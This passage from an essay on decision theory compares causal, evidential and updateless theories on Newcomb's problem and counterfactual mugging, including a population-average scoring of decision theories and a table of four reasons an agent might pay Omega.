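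He also limits the complaint about poverty to agents who once expected to do better by acting differently. Suppose an agent's initial beliefs already include the contents of both transparent boxes. It never expected that taking one box would make it rich, so it has no earlier judgement to go against. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* applies the same restriction to sure losses, treating them as irrelevant if the agent was never in a position to foresee them.

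Some of the disagreement may be about what decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who traces part of it to different answers to "what is the project of decision theory?" Someone designing an agent needs to know which procedure will produce good results, while someone facing a choice needs to know which act to perform.

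In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) considers a version of the designer's question. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt a decision theory, for instance through education, and scores each theory by the average utility that would result. This differs from comparing people who already follow different theories, who may also differ in other ways.

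Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if the beliefs each theory relies on are correct and a person's theory can affect her utility only through the act it leads her to choose. The second condition works like a narrow standard of fairness. Under the same conditions, the best theory is what he calls personal decision theory, in which each person maximises her own utility instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking would benefit 60 people in 100 and harm the rest, and a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. On Sjölander's definitions, CDT leads everyone to smoke, for an average of 0.6. If each person knew how smoking would affect her and chose accordingly, the average would be 1.

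Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because a predictor may respond to the theory itself. In Sjölander's model, the average payoff under a theory is

$1,000 × P(takes both boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(predictor expects one box)

Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. CDT scores better if Δ is below 1,000/1,000,000, or one in a thousand. A predictor who goes only by people's age and sex would make the same forecasts whichever theory they had learned, so Δ is zero and CDT earns each person an extra $1,000. If she reads eye movements or brain activity, she may notice the change. If Δ is one half, CDT costs each person $499,000 on average. The predictor's accuracy in the existing population doesn't determine Δ, because she may rely on clues that imposing CDT wouldn't change.

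Sjölander's comparison covers EDT, CDT and personal decision theory, but the same score can be used for counterfactual mugging. In that case, getting everyone to pay on tails raises the average only if the policy-maker acts before Omega makes its forecasts and the forecasts reflect the change. A designer therefore needs to know when the agent will start using its new theory. Someone who has seen tails can't learn from the score whether she should still act as the designer of an earlier agent would have wanted.

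### Reasons to follow a policy one never chose

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* discusses possible reasons for someone who was not born an updateless agent to behave like one. These reasons lead to different behaviour, especially if the agent is "born into" the problem, with no earlier chance to commit. The table covers three reasons from the post and the ordinary wish to have a good reputation with predictors.

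| Reason to pay Omega | With no earlier chance to commit | If the wager is on a digit already known |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with a general commitment | No longer applies | Applies only if the agent committed before learning the digit |
| Care for other possible selves | Still applies | Requires care for impossible situations |
| Uncertainty about being a simulation | Still applies | Unclear |
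| Reputation with future predictors | Still applies | Still applies |

An agent can make a general commitment without having heard of a particular problem, but what it commits to depends on the decision theory it holds at the time. If it commits after Omega's forecast but before the toss, CDT and EDT disagree, just as they do about a contract offered at that stage. An agent that followed CDT when it committed still refuses to pay after tails, while one that followed EDT can have reason to pay.

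*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that an EDT agent has to understand the situation fully, and have a chance to commit, before it sees what the boxes contain. A general commitment makes the first requirement easier to meet, but the agent still needs a chance to make it before looking. An agent that first considers the matter after seeing tails can commit for all future tosses and still consistently refuse this time. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends a policy of this sort, in which you become updateless with respect to your current prior but keep the updates you have already made.

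An agent that cares about its possible self in the heads history has a reason to pay even if it has always known that the coin landed tails. But this reason comes from its values, so it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't share them. This kind of care is also hard to extend to mathematics. *Disentangling four motivations* treats concern for a world in which a known digit of pi is different as close to nonsensical. A commenter suggested that an agent that knows the digit is odd might instead care about an agent that doesn't know, which has reason to consider both possibilities.

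An agent that may be a simulation can have a selfish or an ordinary altruistic reason to pay, even without a past commitment. But the post points out that simulating a very capable agent in full would take a lot of computation, and a rougher simulation might choose differently. Omega could also simulate an agent that reasons the same way but has a different goal, such as making staplers instead of paperclips. Omega would learn just as much from its choice, but the simulated agent would have no wish to help the real one, so a CDT agent would have little reason to pay.

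Reputation gives an agent a reason to pay now if other predictors will learn of its choice or use that choice to forecast its later behaviour. This reason applies without an earlier commitment or an updateless theory, since a CDT agent that updates would also pay for a sufficiently valuable reputation. Nesov's stipulations rule out this reason.

The post's remaining motive for UDT is dissatisfaction with every alternative. Its author thinks most of the support for UDT comes from the trouble updating agents have with beliefs about their own position, including the Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty. An updateless agent can act without such beliefs. A commenter replied that anyone who forms beliefs has to say how likely she would be to exist and observe what she does if a given theory of the world were true, so declining to update only gives a different answer to that question.

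This motive doesn't depend on an earlier chance to commit, but it supports paying only if the other theories' failures are worse than giving up $100 and getting nothing one values in return. Suppose an agent first hears of the game after tails, is sure that it is real, expects to meet no more predictors and doesn't care about the heads history. None of the four reasons in the table applies to this agent. To show that it should still pay, a defender of UDT has to argue that an agent should choose by its prior even if it has never used that prior to make a plan.
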